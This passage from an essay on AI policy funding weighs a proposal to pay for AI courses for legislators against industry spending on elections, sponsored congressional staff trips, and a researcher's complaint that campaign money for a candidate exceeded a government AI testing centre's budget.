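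Both results suggest that officials will listen to evidence when someone brings it to them, but neither shows that a general course on AI would lead to better AI laws. O'Farrell's claim that education is a "far better use" of the money is plausible mainly because the courses are cheap and unlikely to do harm, while the money spent on the Bores race helped elect a man whose AI agenda was much the same.

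### When teaching becomes lobbying

Industry-funded education can be a form of lobbying. O'Farrell recognized this, asking for "genuine, rigorous learning" and ruling out "promotional roadshows". Congressional staff already go on trips that look more like roadshows. Moore (2025) reports in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* that staffers spent part of their August recess on sponsored trips, which included conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. Executives and lobbyists could make their case in person, and the agendas typically included no watchdog groups to respond.

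A commentary on the Brazilian study, *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), warns that officials may face too much information, with "numerous motivated actors" offering selected evidence. If so, a company could exploit the mayors' openness to research by presenting only the studies that favour light rules.

House rules give such a company a reason to work through universities. An organisation that employs lobbyists may sponsor trips only to one-day events, but universities are exempt, so Stanford can host staffers for three days. Stanford must tell the House ethics committee if anyone else helped pay for the trip, and in 2025 it said that it was the sole sponsor.

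The institute O'Farrell holds up as a model may not accept the industry's money. *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, Best of AI's summary of a 2023 news report, says that a philanthropy, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, paid most of the boot camp's costs that year. Russell Wald, then HAI's director of policy, said his division took no corporate funding. If that is still its policy, Stanford would have to turn down the sponsorship O'Farrell proposes or give up part of what makes the course credible.

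Donors could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund for several years in advance, with no say over the teachers or the curriculum. Leading the Future's donors would have little reason to agree, because legislators who understood AI better might keep the state laws these donors want Congress to override, or pass stricter ones.

### Informed legislators can still be afraid

O'Farrell wants legislators who are "informed enough, and independent enough" to write good AI laws. Courses would help only with being informed. If a legislator expects an $8 million campaign against her for leading on an AI bill, she will still expect it after three days of training at Stanford. Training might make her more confident that the bill is worth the risk, but it could also make her a more obvious target, as Bores's expertise may have done for him.

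This objection would fail if donors moved their money from elections to education, because the threat would shrink as election spending fell. But the industry can afford both. Andreessen Horowitz sent Perault to teach at Stanford while funding Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $40 million for public education and policy work to a group whose super PACs were also spending on candidates.

AI companies were already funding much of what O'Farrell suggests when he wrote. In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to put $23 million into an academy where an American teachers' union would train its members to use AI. That October the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and one other cause. That is 200 times the sum O'Farrell wanted to redirect, although a commitment is not yet money spent. The foundation announced it about six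 weeks after Greg Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million. Funding research evidently doesn't keep people in the industry from spending on elections as well, so O'Farrell's proposal depends on donors agreeing to stop.

### Ecoffet's complaint about the money for Bores

Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to the other side. He complained that the money backing Bores exceeded the yearly budget of CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models. If people who worry about dangerous AI have only so much to give, he has a point, because the same money could have paid for a year of the technical work that safety laws rely on.

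One reply is that donors couldn't simply have given the money to CAISI instead. Congress sets CAISI's budget, and a government tester that relied on gifts from AI companies or their employees would have an obvious conflict of interest. But donors who wanted more testing could have given to independent nonprofits that do it.

A stronger reply is that a member of Congress might secure far more money for CAISI than a campaign costs. Suppose that Bores, once elected, could have won CAISI an extra $20 million a year for ten years, or $200 million in total. Spending $21 million to elect him would then break even on average if it raised the chance of that outcome by 10.5 percentage points. The numbers are invented, and a first-term congressman would have been unlikely to get anything close to that much.

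The reply is also weaker for this race than for most, because the winner, Lasher, supported AI rules too. Bores was likely to lead on AI, while Lasher was likely to vote for the same policies. Bores's backers were paying for that difference, which is worth much less than $200 million to the testing centre. They were also paying to show other legislators that someone would defend them. Whether that was worth more than a year of testing depends on how many legislators were afraid in the first place.
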